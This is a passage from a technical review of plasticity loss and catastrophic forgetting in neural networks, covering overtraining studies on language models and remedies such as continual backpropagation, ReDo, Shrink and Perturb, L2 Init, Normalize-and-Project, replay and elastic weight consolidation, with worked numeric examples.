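Ordinary pretraining mixes its sources instead of switching abruptly between them. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues therefore trained the 5-, 12- and 27-million-parameter models on a constant mixture of all eight languages, and tested how quickly they could learn Vietnamese every 5 billion tokens. All three eventually learned it more slowly, and the smallest declined sooner than the largest. Plasticity loss therefore does not require abrupt switches, which Liu and Mou suspected of causing much of the loss in earlier experiments.

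Switching languages may still speed up the loss. The 27-million-parameter model became worse than at its first probe after 320 billion tokens of rotating languages, compared with 475 billion tokens of the mixture. But the first probe came after 40 billion tokens in the rotating experiment and after only 5 billion in the mixture experiment. The model trained on the mixture had therefore had less time to benefit from other languages, so its first score may have been easier to beat. This could explain some of the difference.

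By 475 billion tokens, this model had trained on about 17,000 tokens per parameter, compared with about 1,900 for Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta that trained on 15 trillion tokens. No one has run the constant-mixture test on a model larger than 27 million parameters, so it is unclear how much the result matters for ordinary pretraining.

### Weights, dormant units and attention heads

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues looked inside the models for changes that might explain the decline. None matched it consistently:

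- **Weight size.** The average size of the parameters tended to grow. In the 53-million model, it grew while the model was still getting better at learning Vietnamese. In the 106-million model, it shrank from the 8th cycle to the 20th, while learning was getting worse.
- **Dormant units.** These accumulated in particular layers. More than 95% of the units in one layer of the 53-million model became dormant, as did nearly 80% in one layer of the 106-million model. In the 12-million model, which lost more plasticity, the share stopped rising after the fifth cycle.
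- **Attention heads.** Each attention layer contains several heads, and each head spreads a total weight of 1 over the current and earlier tokens. Some heads came to spread it almost evenly, and others put nearly all of it on a few tokens.

To measure how widely a head spreads its attention, the researchers used entropy:

entropy = −(sum of p × ln p)

where p is the weight on each token. Equal weights on 1,000 tokens give an entropy of 6.9, and putting all the weight on one token gives 0. They called a head lazy if its average entropy was above 90% of the maximum and collapsed if it was below 10%. The share of collapsed heads rose in the 53-million model but fell in the 106-million one. Lazy heads became more common before the onset in the 106-million model, but only after it in the 12-million model.

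Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, found that a measure called knowledge entropy fell as models became less able to learn. They used OLMo, a family of open models whose developers released copies saved throughout pretraining. They trained copies of the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models on biomedical abstracts mixed with 130 invented passages, then tested recall of the invented facts. Copies from late in pretraining learned these facts less well than earlier copies and lost more of their existing abilities.

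Their measure, knowledge entropy, applies the same formula to each unit's share of its layer's activity, so it falls as the model comes to rely on fewer units. It correlated at 0.94 with how well the copies learned. Two quantities that both fall steadily during training can easily correlate this strongly, but Kim and colleagues also tested the idea directly by scaling up the weights feeding the least active half of the units in the final copy. The model then learned more and forgot less, though it still did worse than copies from the middle of pretraining. Relying on too few units is therefore probably part of the problem.

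### Longer pretraining and worse fine-tuning

Developers often pretrain models for much longer than is efficient for reaching a given loss, because a small, heavily trained model is cheap to run. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that this extra pretraining can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B from different stages of pretraining to follow instructions. The copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the 2.3-trillion-token copy before fine-tuning, but afterwards it scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. Overall, it did about as well as a copy pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens. The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not see it in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained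 on up to 3 trillion tokens.

To find the cause, they pretrained models of 15 million to 90 million parameters on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens and then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had been pretrained longer. Longer pretraining improves a model but also makes it more fragile, and beyond some point the added fragility outweighs the improvement.

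Springer and colleagues proved that this happens in a simplified network, with two layers of width d and no activation function, which learns patterns in its data one at a time, strongest first. If the noise in each weight has variance γ², learning a pattern of strength σ changes the noisy network's expected loss by about

2dγ²σ − σ²

Learning a pattern of strength σ removes an error of σ², but the noise then disturbs the weights that represent the pattern, which adds 2dγ²σ to the loss. If d is 100 and γ is 0.05, 2dγ² is 0.5, so learning any pattern weaker than 0.5 raises the loss overall. For example, learning a pattern of strength 2 lowers the loss by 3, but learning one of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.06.

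### Is overtraining the same as loss of plasticity?

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues treat overtraining as a form of plasticity loss. They point out that their formula predicts onsets consistent with the OLMo results, at 1.8 trillion tokens for a 1-billion-parameter model and 9 trillion for a 7-billion-parameter one. But a range of formulas would fit one model that declined and another that did not, and the two studies measured different things.

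After fine-tuning, a model may do worse because it learned the new task poorly or because it forgot earlier material. Springer and colleagues measured both effects in the small models, using the best fine-tuning learning rate for each new task. Very long pretraining eventually worsened performance on the new task in two of the six tasks and on the original text in four. Most of the harm was therefore forgetting, with some loss of the ability to learn.

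Later work treats overtraining mainly as a problem of forgetting. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, approximate the damage from fine-tuning as

rise in original loss ≈ ½ × (distance the weights move)² × curvature

The curvature is measured on the original loss, in the direction the weights move. If the weights move a distance of 0.1, the loss rises by 0.05 when the curvature is 10 and by 0.15 when it is 30. Prakash and colleagues found a different fault in networks that could no longer learn, where the loss on a new task curved in too few directions.

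*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) attributes the higher curvature to the usual practice of lowering the learning rate during pretraining. Rofin and colleagues estimated curvature by adding noise to a model's weights and measuring how much its predictions changed. In SmolLM3-3B and Apertus-8B, two open models whose developers kept the learning rate constant until late in pretraining, the estimate stayed flat and then rose sharply when the learning rate fell. In SmolLM3-3B, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove causation. The small models of Springer and colleagues all ended at a learning rate of zero, yet those with longer pretraining were more fragile. However, a longer run also spends more steps at low learning rates, so the effects of training length and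 learning rate are hard to separate.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up in each task, so a falling rate cannot explain the results with Vietnamese. Rofin and colleagues describe overtrained models as more prone to learn new material and forget old, which is nearly the opposite of plasticity loss. But they did not measure how well the models handled unseen examples of the new task. Kim and colleagues found that late copies were worse at both learning and remembering. Overtraining and plasticity loss probably overlap, but the evidence does not support treating them as one phenomenon.

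### Pretraining settings that make later training more effective

If lowering the learning rate makes models fragile, keeping it constant should help. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, using models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The constant-rate models scored 1.7 and 0.8 points lower than the best falling-rate models before fine-tuning, but 0.3 and 1.1 points higher afterwards. The advantage was 0.7 points for a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on 2 trillion tokens. These gains are modest, but the reversal was consistent across model sizes and training lengths.

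Watts and colleagues reduced curvature more directly with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method designed to find weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. They took a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model that had been pretrained on 4 trillion tokens and used this method to train it on another 50 billion. After fine-tuning on mathematics problems, the model forgot 31% less than a copy that had received the standard training.

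Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, changed the strength of weight decay instead. In language-model training, weight decay usually acts separately from the gradient step:

new weight = weight after gradient step − learning rate × strength × old weight

The usual strength is 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.001, this shrinks a weight by 0.01% at every step.

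Han and colleagues pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different strengths and fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. On the six reasoning tasks, a strength of 1.0 gave the best results for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the most efficient amount for reducing pretraining loss. For a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, the best strength was 0.3. Its pretraining loss was slightly higher than with the usual setting (2.621 against 2.609), but it performed better after fine-tuning.

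A model may do better after fine-tuning because it started with more useful features, not because it learns faster. Han and colleagues found some evidence for this explanation. With stronger weight decay, a simple linear classifier could more easily read the sentiment or topic of a text from the model's internal outputs. They also caution that for very large or heavily trained models, the increase in pretraining loss may outweigh the benefit. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.1 throughout, so it remains unknown whether a higher value would delay the decline they observed.

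### Learning new facts after trillions of tokens

Models with billions of parameters can still learn after very long pretraining. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) further trained six open models, with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, on web pages collected after their original training data ended, then tested them on questions about news from the later period. Five of the six models improved, and the average score across all six rose by 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1. The exception was Llama-3.2-1B, which had been pretrained on up to 9 trillion tokens, the most for its size of any model in the study.

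Models with more pretraining tokens per parameter tended to gain less (rank correlation −0.63). With so few models, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance, and the models also differed in design and training data. Gemma-3-1B was pretrained on about 2 trillion tokens, slightly more than the amount at which a billion-parameter model was predicted to start losing plasticity, yet its gain of 0.07 was one of the largest. If it had begun to lose plasticity, the loss was too small to stop it learning new facts.

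## Which methods keep a network able to learn, and what do they cost?

Several methods have kept networks learning for hundreds or thousands of tasks, although none of the well-known ones has worked in every test. Some replace or disturb part of the weights during training, which restores some of the randomness of a fresh network. Others limit how gradient descent can change the weights. Most need careful tuning, and a setting strong enough to prevent loss of plasticity can also limit performance on the current task.

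### Continual backpropagation

Continual backpropagation is ordinary training with one addition: from time to time it replaces the least useful hidden unit in a layer with a new random one. Dohare and colleagues judge a unit's usefulness by how strongly it affects the next layer. At every step, they update a running average for each unit:

new utility = 0.99 × old utility + 0.01 × |output| × (sum of |outgoing weights|)

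For example, unit A outputs 2 and has outgoing weights of 0.01 and −0.02, so its current contribution is 2 × (0.01 + 0.02) = 0.06. Unit B outputs 0.1 and has outgoing weights of 1 and −2, so its contribution is 0.1 × (1 + 2) = 0.3. If these values persist, the algorithm will replace A before B, even though A is more active.

After each training step, the algorithm does the following in every hidden layer:

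1. It adds one to each unit's age and updates the utilities.
2. It counts the units whose age exceeds a maturity threshold, multiplies that number by the replacement rate and adds the result to a counter.
3. When the counter passes 1, it takes the mature unit with the lowest utility, draws new incoming weights from the distribution used at the start of training, and sets the outgoing weights to zero.
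4. It resets that unit's utility and age to zero and subtracts 1 from the counter.

The new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so it does not disturb the next layer at first. Its utility is therefore also zero, and without the maturity threshold it would be the next unit replaced. It needs this protection because no gradient reaches its incoming weights until its outgoing weights have moved away from zero.

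The replacement rate is very small. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the last hidden layer had 512 units and the rate was 0.00001, so the counter rose by about 0.00512 per update and the algorithm replaced one unit roughly every 200 updates. With the first five classes, a pass through the data took 25 updates, so the algorithm replaced one unit about every eight passes. But the full run had about a million updates, enough for some 5,400 replacements in that layer.

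With this method, the CIFAR-100 network no longer fell behind fresh ones. It reached 76.1% accuracy on all 100 classes and had almost no dead units. In Continual ImageNet, continual backpropagation did better than every other method that Dohare and colleagues tested. Its final accuracy was only slightly above a fresh network's, but on the 5,000th task it reached its best accuracy in about 10 passes through the data, while a fresh network needed about 125. It had evidently kept something useful from earlier tasks.

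Dohare and colleagues acknowledge that the utility formula is a heuristic. The formula also suits some activation functions better than others. A tanh unit whose output is close to 1 or −1 scores highly even though it is saturated and can hardly learn. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026), which tests the method on robot learning, therefore redefines the utility to favour less saturated units.

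### Other ways to choose what to replace

ReDo, which Sokar and colleagues proposed along with their measure of dormancy, scores units only by their activity. At fixed intervals, it resets every unit whose score is at or below a threshold. If A and B were the only units in their layer, the average output would be 1.05 and B's score would be just under 0.1. With a threshold of 0.1, ReDo would reset B, the unit that continual backpropagation would keep. ReDo also resets nothing when no unit is dormant, whereas continual backpropagation keeps replacing units at a steady rate.

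A fixed threshold treats all units alike, although some useful units respond only to rare inputs. In *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning*, Farias and Jozefiak (2024) instead compare each unit with its own past. They reset a unit when its silence has lasted improbably long given its usual firing rate. For a unit that normally fires on half of all inputs, independently each time, ten silent inputs in a row have a probability of about 0.001. A unit that fires on 1% of inputs would have to stay silent for nearly 700 inputs to reach the same probability. They report that their method consistently beat its competitors on a range of problems and network designs.

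Hernandez-Garcia, Dohare and colleagues (2025), in *Reinitializing weights vs units for maintaining plasticity in neural networks*, replace individual weights rather than whole units. They call this selective weight reinitialisation. In its most successful version, the utility of a weight is

utility = |weight × gradient|

which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.001 has a utility of 0.0005, while a weight of 0.02 with a gradient of 0.3 has a utility of 0.006, so here the larger weight matters less. At regular intervals, the algorithm draws new random values for all weights whose utility is at or below a set fraction of the layer's average.

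The simplest approach is to reset whole layers, usually the last few, on a schedule without measuring anything, as *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) describes. This discards everything those layers have learned. An agent with a large replay buffer can relearn it from stored experience, but Dohare and colleagues point out that if an agent has little or no buffer, resetting its entire network would return its performance to its starting level.

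### Shrink and Perturb

Shrink and Perturb, which Ash and Adams designed to fix warm starts, changes every weight a little instead of replacing a few:

new weight = shrink factor × old weight + noise factor × random number

Shrinking the weights makes a classifier less confident without changing its answers. In a ReLU network with three layers of weights and no biases, halving every weight divides the outputs by eight but keeps them in the same order. The noise can reactivate dead units and makes cloned units differ from each other.

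*CoPeP* (2026), a benchmark for protein language models, applies the formula once at the start of each task and draws the random numbers from the distribution of the initial weights. Dohare and colleagues apply a much weaker version at every step, which amounts to L2 regularisation plus noise. In Online Permuted MNIST, this version almost eliminated the decline when the amount of noise was right. Too much noise made loss of plasticity much worse, and too little had no effect. On CIFAR-100, this version reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it.

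In *CoPeP*, all the continual-learning methods, including Shrink and Perturb, did better than plain continued training. This is useful evidence from a more realistic problem, but the best method replayed older data, and a model can score better without having kept more of its plasticity.

### Penalties on the weights

L2 regularisation stops weights from growing, but it does not reliably revive dead units. The dead ReLU unit in the earlier example has weights of −0.4 and −0.2, a bias of −0.1 and inputs between 0 and 1. If L2 regularisation halves both weights and the bias, the unit's sum also halves but stays negative on every input. In Online Permuted MNIST, networks with L2 regularisation kept accumulating dead units and losing diversity. Their accuracy still declined, though less than that of networks without regularisation.

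Another penalty, L2 Init, pulls each weight towards its own initial value instead of towards zero. *FIRE* gives the reasoning, which is that a network is at its most plastic when it is new. The term added to the loss is

penalty = strength × sum of (weight − initial weight)²

If the dead unit began with weights of 0.5 and −0.3 and a bias of 0.1, halfway back to those values it has weights of 0.05 and −0.25 and a bias of 0. Its sum is positive when the first input is 1 and the second is 0, so the unit is active again and gradients can reach it. The penalty should also separate cloned units, because each has a different starting point.

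L2 Init requires a stored copy of the initial weights, and its pull toward them may interfere with learning a task that needs very different weights. The right strength also varies widely. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* uses strengths from 0.00001 to 0.01 for different networks and datasets. L2 Init needs careful tuning, according to *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026).

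Spectral regularisation penalises the largest singular value of each layer's weight matrix, which is the most the layer can stretch any input. Keeping this value near 1 prevents signals and gradients from growing out of control as they pass through many layers, without pulling every weight towards zero.

### Normalisation with control of the weights

*Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* tests remedies for each fault separately and then combines the best ones. The most effective pair was layer normalisation and L2 regularisation. Layer normalisation keeps the inputs to the activation functions centred on zero, which makes units less likely to become always off or always on. L2 regularisation limits the growth of the weights, which normalisation alone does not.

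The Google DeepMind researchers trained three types of network with this pair and the Adam optimiser on 20 altered versions of CIFAR-10 in turn, with 75,000 training steps on each version. Accuracy tended to rise from one task to the next. They also trained networks on wildlife photographs from one camera location at a time, changing the location every 2,000 steps. Some locations were harder than others, but the networks with both remedies reached a lower loss on the later ones, by a widening margin. Resetting dead units also beat standard training on the artificial tasks, although it sometimes slowed learning within a task.

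Layer normalisation before the activation function also means that a dead ReLU unit can still receive a gradient, according to Lyle and colleagues. For example, if a layer has two units with sums of −3 and 4, a simplified normalisation that only divides both by the length of the pair, which is 5, gives −0.6 and 0.8. ReLU then turns the first into zero. If the first sum rose to −2, the length would fall to 4.47 and the second result would rise to 0.89. The dead unit therefore still affects the output through the other unit. The gradient is small, but Adam divides out its size and may take a step large enough to revive the unit.

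Lyle and colleagues replaced L2 regularisation with a stricter control in a method they call Normalize-and-Project. It places a normalisation layer before every activation function and regularly rescales each layer's weights to their initial norm:

new weights = old weights × (initial norm ÷ current norm)

Rescaling the weights keeps their growth from lowering the effective learning rate. In one Atari agent, rescaling every 1,000 steps gave nearly the same results as rescaling at every step. Rescaling also matched or slightly improved on the performance of networks trained without it, both on standard image datasets and in a language model with 400 million parameters.

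Developers who use Normalize-and-Project must set their own learning-rate schedule when learning depends on a falling rate, as it does in agents like DQN. Fixing the weight norm can also slow training. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, rescaling each layer's weights to their initial norm slowed learning, but normalising the layers' outputs did not.

### Changing the activation function or the targets

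The CReLU activation function can prevent dead units by turning each weighted sum z into two outputs, ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z), so that one of them is active unless z is exactly zero. *NeuMoSync* (2026) cites a finding by Abbas and colleagues that CReLU helps to prevent dead units. But it does not prevent linearised ones. If z is positive on every input, the first output is a straight-line function and the second is always zero. CReLU also doubles the number of outputs, so the next layer needs twice as many incoming weights.

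None of these remedies fully deals with numerical targets that have a large average, though layer normalisation reduces the harm. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* therefore replaces predicting a number with classification. The network assigns probabilities to a row of whole numbers, so a target of 3.7 becomes 30% on 3 and 70% on 4, and a high target no longer requires a large output. In an agent that classified images for rewards with a discount factor of 0.99, this appeared to remove the loss of plasticity completely. With a discount factor of 0 it did not, because the predictions became so confident that any new target produced a spike in the loss. Mixing some uniform probability into the targets reduced that problem.

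### Comparing the remedies on the same problems

The ranking of the remedies depends heavily on the network. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained fully connected networks on 1,000 Permuted MNIST tasks with stochastic gradient descent. They tuned each method separately for each network and averaged the results over 30 runs. The table shows how well three replacement methods maintained accuracy.

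| Units per layer | Layer normalisation | Continual backpropagation | ReDo | Selective weight reinitialisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | no | stable | stable | stable |
| 100 | yes | declined | less accurate than replacing weights | stable |
| 10 | no | fell early, then stable | fell early, then stable | stable |
| 10 | yes | larger fall | larger fall | stable |

Replacing one unit in a layer of ten removes a tenth of the layer, so replacing single weights unsurprisingly does less damage. One possible reason that replacing units causes trouble with layer normalisation is that a new unit changes the mean and variance of its layer, which alters the outputs of all the other units even though the new unit's outgoing weights are zero. Plain L2 regularisation remained a strong competitor. Selective weight reinitialisation equalled or beat it in three of the four networks but did worse in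 the fourth.

The same researchers then trained vision Transformers on the growing CIFAR-100 problem, with 20 runs per method. With all 100 classes, the continually trained network was almost 10% less accurate than a fresh one. They found that γ, a learned scaling factor in the normalisation layers, had shrunk drastically, which weakened the gradients passing through those layers. Replacing γ with 1 + γ reduced the gap to 4%. This probably helped because L2 regularisation pulls γ towards zero, which used to switch the layer off but now leaves it with a normal scale of 1.

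This small change removed more than half of the gap on its own, and without it none of the replacement methods narrowed the gap. With it, selective weight reinitialisation brought the network closer to a fresh one but did not close the gap. Continual backpropagation and ReDo became unstable at the last stage. Shrink and Perturb prevented the instability but not the loss of plasticity.

Prakash and colleagues counted a method as successful if it outperformed a network reset at every change of task. L2 regularisation failed this test on Continual ImageNet, continual backpropagation failed it on the growing CIFAR-100 problem, and layer normalisation with L2 regularisation failed it on Permuted MNIST. Their own method, which combines L2 regularisation with a penalty for low effective rank, passed on every problem. The first two failures contradict the results of Dohare and colleagues, who found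 that L2 regularisation worked on Continual ImageNet and that continual backpropagation worked on CIFAR-100. Differences in tuning or network design may explain the conflict, but it shows that success on one benchmark is weak evidence that a method will work on others, or even on the same benchmark in another laboratory.

In reinforcement learning, L2 regularisation alone stopped the simulated ant's decline only at a strength of 0.001, which made the weights so small that the agent could not commit to a good gait. Adding continual backpropagation let Dohare and colleagues use a tenth of that strength, and the ant kept improving for all 50 million steps. The Walker robot still declined somewhat with L2 regularisation alone, but not with the combination. In a comparison that Dohare and colleagues call preliminary, ReDo with L2 regularisation did much better than standard PPO but worse than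 L2 regularisation alone. All the modified agents also used Adam with equal decay rates, so their lead over standard PPO is not entirely due to the remedies.

*Forager* compares remedies in agents that already have layer normalisation. For PPO, L2 Init completely prevented the loss of plasticity, while L2 regularisation and Shrink and Perturb prevented most of it. The methods that helped DQN were L2 Init, CReLU and ReDo. DQN had shown no severe loss of plasticity in that environment, so those gains may have had another cause.

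Remedies may differ less in their results once the effective learning rate is controlled. According to *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry*, adding ReDo, L2 Init or Shrink and Perturb to Normalize-and-Project produces nearly equal results. This suggests that much of the earlier difference between them came from how well each limited weight growth.

### Why two research groups disagreed about normalisation

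Dohare and colleagues report that normalisation made loss of plasticity worse, but the Google DeepMind researchers made normalisation half of their main remedy. Much of this disagreement comes from differences between the tests.

The Alberta group tested normalisation in Online Permuted MNIST, where the network sees one image at a time. They used online normalisation, which estimates each unit's mean and variance from the stream, and did not combine it with L2 regularisation. The network was more accurate than a standard one at first and less accurate later. Growing weights could produce this pattern by gradually lowering the effective learning rate.

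Another difference is that the Alberta group used stochastic gradient descent in this test, while the Google DeepMind researchers used Adam, which can turn the small gradients that reach a dead unit into useful steps. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues accept most of this account in their 2025 paper. They write that layer normalisation prevented plasticity loss in the work of Lyle and colleagues only when the weights were also rescaled.

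The groups' results still differ on whether normalisation plus L2 regularisation is enough. In the CIFAR-100 experiment of Dohare and colleagues, the standard network had both, with batch normalisation instead of layer normalisation, and still ended 5% less accurate than a fresh one. That experiment measured accuracy on unseen images, whereas *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* mainly studies trainability, and over sequences of only 20 tasks, compared with 800 in Online Permuted MNIST. There is therefore good evidence that the combination preserves trainability over tens of long tasks, but less evidence that it works for longer sequences or preserves generalisation.

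### Does continued learning need randomness?

Dohare and colleagues go further, arguing from their experiments that gradient descent is not enough and that sustained learning "requires a random, non-gradient component". They also state that only algorithms that keep injecting diversity maintain plasticity indefinitely.

Their own results contradict a strict reading of this claim. L2 regularisation adds no randomness, yet networks that used it kept improving over at least 5,000 tasks of Continual ImageNet. Random batches of training data cannot explain this, because the networks that failed had them too. L2 Init, and layer normalisation combined with L2 regularisation, also prevented loss of plasticity in some tests without adding randomness during training. However, Prakash and colleagues could not reproduce the success of L2 regularisation on Continual ImageNet, so that result may depend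 on the set-up.

The strongest argument for adding randomness comes from networks that are already damaged. Neither gradient descent nor L2 regularisation can separate units that have become exact clones. Joudaki and colleagues found that normalisation helps prevent such damage but does not undo it, while switching to continual backpropagation restored plasticity. *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning* also gives a theoretical argument that resets are necessary, based on gradient descent training a single ReLU unit on adversarially chosen targets. Because these targets are a worst case, the argument shows that gradient descent can fail without resets, but not that it will fail on ordinary data.

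Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing two versions of selective weight reinitialisation that chose weights in the same way. One gave these weights new random values, and the other set them to the mean of the initial distribution, which is usually zero. Only the random version maintained plasticity. L2 regularisation also kept accuracy mostly flat in the same experiment, so the resets needed randomness to work, but random resets were not the only way to preserve plasticity.

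Networks seem to need a process that keeps their weights small, their units active and their features distinct. Fresh randomness helps keep units active and features distinct, and L2 Init may do the same by reusing the randomness of the original weights. No experiment can establish that any of these methods works indefinitely.

### The costs of staying plastic

Most of these methods add little computation. Continual backpropagation stores an age and a utility for each unit, and selective weight reinitialisation uses gradients that training already computes. L2 Init needs more memory because it stores a copy of every initial weight.

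Tuning takes far more computation. To choose settings for Continual ImageNet, Dohare and colleagues ran every combination ten times and picked the one with the highest average accuracy over 5,000 tasks. A system in use processes its data only once, so its developers must choose the settings before they know how the data will change. In Online Permuted MNIST, L2 regularisation and Shrink and Perturb reduced the loss of plasticity only within a small range of settings. Outside that range, they made it worse than doing nothing. Continual backpropagation worked with a wide range of replacement rates on the same problem, but it was sensitive to the rate when training the simulated ant, even with L2 regularisation added for stability.

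The remedies can also reduce performance on the current task. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* reports that L2 regularisation slows learning, and that it interfered with agents playing Atari games. The researchers therefore gave those agents layer normalisation alone, which brought modest improvements across 57 games. In language models, stronger weight decay can improve later fine-tuning while slightly raising pretraining loss.

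Replacement methods may also make a network forget earlier tasks. Continual backpropagation and selective weight reinitialisation both measure usefulness only on current data, so they can erase a unit or weight that was essential to an old task. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues think such methods probably make forgetting worse, and suggest measuring usefulness on old data as well as new.

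## Can a system keep learning without losing what it knows?

Developers can prevent most catastrophic forgetting by mixing old data into later training, if they have kept enough of it or can regenerate it. Otherwise they have to restrict how the network changes, which can work against the methods that keep it able to learn. A few methods address both forgetting and the loss of the ability to learn, but researchers have tested them mainly on small networks or short sequences of tasks. Many companies avoid both problems by retraining from scratch, which costs more.

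### How new learning overwrites old

Consider a network with two weights, w and v, and no activation function:

output = w × first input + v × second input

In task A, the inputs are 1 and 0 and the target is 2. Training moves w to 2 and leaves v at its starting value of 0, because the second input is always 0. In task B, both inputs are 1 and the target is 6. The output starts at 2, and both weights have the same gradient, so they rise together until w is 4 and v is 2. The network now solves task B, but its output for task A is 4 instead of 2.

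The network could have solved both tasks with w = 2 and v = 4. But the loss on task B is zero whenever w and v add up to 6, so training on B alone does nothing to keep w at 2.

### Replaying old examples

Replay mixes examples of earlier tasks into the new training data. Training on A and B together takes the small network to w = 2 and v = 4, because any other setting leaves an error on one of the tasks.

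Storing old examples is usually cheap. *Forget Forgetting* (Cho, Moon and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of storing a terabyte at under $25 a month, while renting a machine with eight graphics processors can cost over $30 an hour. The main expense is therefore training on the old examples again. Some systems cannot store old examples because of privacy rules or limited memory.

A language model can generate its own replay data. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 2 million parameters to add numbers, then to reverse digits, sort them and add modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, each new task destroyed the model's accuracy on the earlier ones. The researchers then had a frozen copy of the model generate examples of the old tasks before each new one. Mixing these examples into the new training data eliminated the forgetting.

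They also trained an instruction-tuned model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to write code in Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. This time they penalised changes in the model's predictions on replayed text:

total loss = loss on new data + λ × change in predictions on replayed text

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, which almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge, whether the text came from the model itself or from another model's training data. Ordinary training on the other model's data made forgetting worse, perhaps because the model had to learn that unfamiliar text as well.

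Replay cannot give a network more capacity. Marek and colleagues pretrained two small models on English and Spanish text and then trained them further on Spanish. The model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The one pretrained on 17,000 could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other. In a related test, every model reached a target loss on Spanish when a penalty meant to limit forgetting was weak, but forgetting was severe. When the penalty was strong, the small or heavily pretrained models failed to reach the target because they had too little capacity to learn Spanish while keeping their English.

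### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation protects old knowledge without storing old examples. After task A, the training program records every weight and estimates how important each one is to that task. It then adds a penalty to the loss on task B:

loss = loss on B + (λ ÷ 2) × sum of importance × (weight − weight after A)²

The penalty acts like a spring on each weight, with a stiffer spring for more important weights. A weight's importance is its Fisher information, which measures how strongly the network's predictions depend on that weight. With squared error, this is proportional to the average squared rate at which the output changes as the weight changes. On task A that rate is 1 for w and 0 for v, so the penalty holds w near 2 and leaves v free. Training on B then ends at w = 2 and v = 4.

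*Why Do Neural Networks Forget* (Zhu and Jin, 2026) notes that the importance of individual weights is hard to estimate reliably in large models or over long sequences of tasks. It also describes an alternative, Learning without Forgetting, which leaves the weights free to change but trains the network to match the outputs of a saved copy of itself while it learns the new task.

### Separate parameters for new material

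Developers can also freeze the old weights and add new ones. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, adds small sets of trainable weights to a frozen language model. Transformer compares these added weights to sticky notes in a cookbook, which suit small changes but could not turn the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual.

Freezing a model's old weights does not guarantee that it will behave as before on old material, because the added weights also affect its outputs. When Marek and colleagues trained a 205-million-parameter model on mathematical text, LoRA, which freezes the old weights and trains added ones, learned less and forgot more than ordinary fine-tuning. Removing the added weights would restore the original model, but it would also remove what the model had learned from the new text.

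Other methods enlarge the network as tasks arrive. Cho and colleagues compared several of these with plain replay on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes arrived in ten groups. With 20 stored images per class, a method called FOSTER reached 66.2% accuracy and replay reached 48.6%. With 400 per class, the gap shrank to 1.6 points (77.3% against 75.7%), and FOSTER took four to five times as long to train.

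### Why remedies for the two problems conflict

Suppose the two-weight network has solved both tasks and then trains for a long time on task A. The weight v has no effect on task A, so a method that resets weights with little current use would reset it, and the network would forget how to do task B. Elastic weight consolidation would keep v at 4. But both weights are now protected, so the network would have trouble learning any later task that needs different values. A larger network has more spare weights, but a long enough series of tasks could use them up too.

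*Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Elsayed and Mahmood, 2024) tested remedies for forgetting and for loss of plasticity on networks that saw each example once, stored none and received no signal when the task changed. One problem rearranged the pixels of MNIST images every 5,000 examples, which made old features useless. Networks trained with a version of elastic weight consolidation adapted to this setting kept losing accuracy. Accuracy held steady with Shrink and Perturb, which shrinks every weight and adds noise.

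Other problems kept the same images but shuffled their labels every 2,500 examples, so a network could reuse its features and relearn only the final layer. On images from 100 classes, the adapted elastic weight consolidation was among the best methods, while Shrink and Perturb remained less accurate. So each method did well on the problem it was designed for and worse on the other.

Replay can also slow new learning. If a tenth of each batch is new and the network already fits the rest almost perfectly, the average gradient is about a tenth as large as on new data alone. Cho and colleagues found that accuracy on new classes fell as they stored more old examples, and they describe this as a loss of plasticity. The fall could have another cause, because a network with few old examples tends to favour the new classes, which raises its score on them. Their better evidence is that, with all the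 old data stored, resetting the network before each task led to a lower training loss than continuing to train it.

### Protecting useful weights and disturbing the rest

Elsayed and Mahmood's own method, utility-based perturbed gradient descent, applies both remedies at once, to different weights:

new weight = old weight − step size × (gradient + noise) × (1 − utility)

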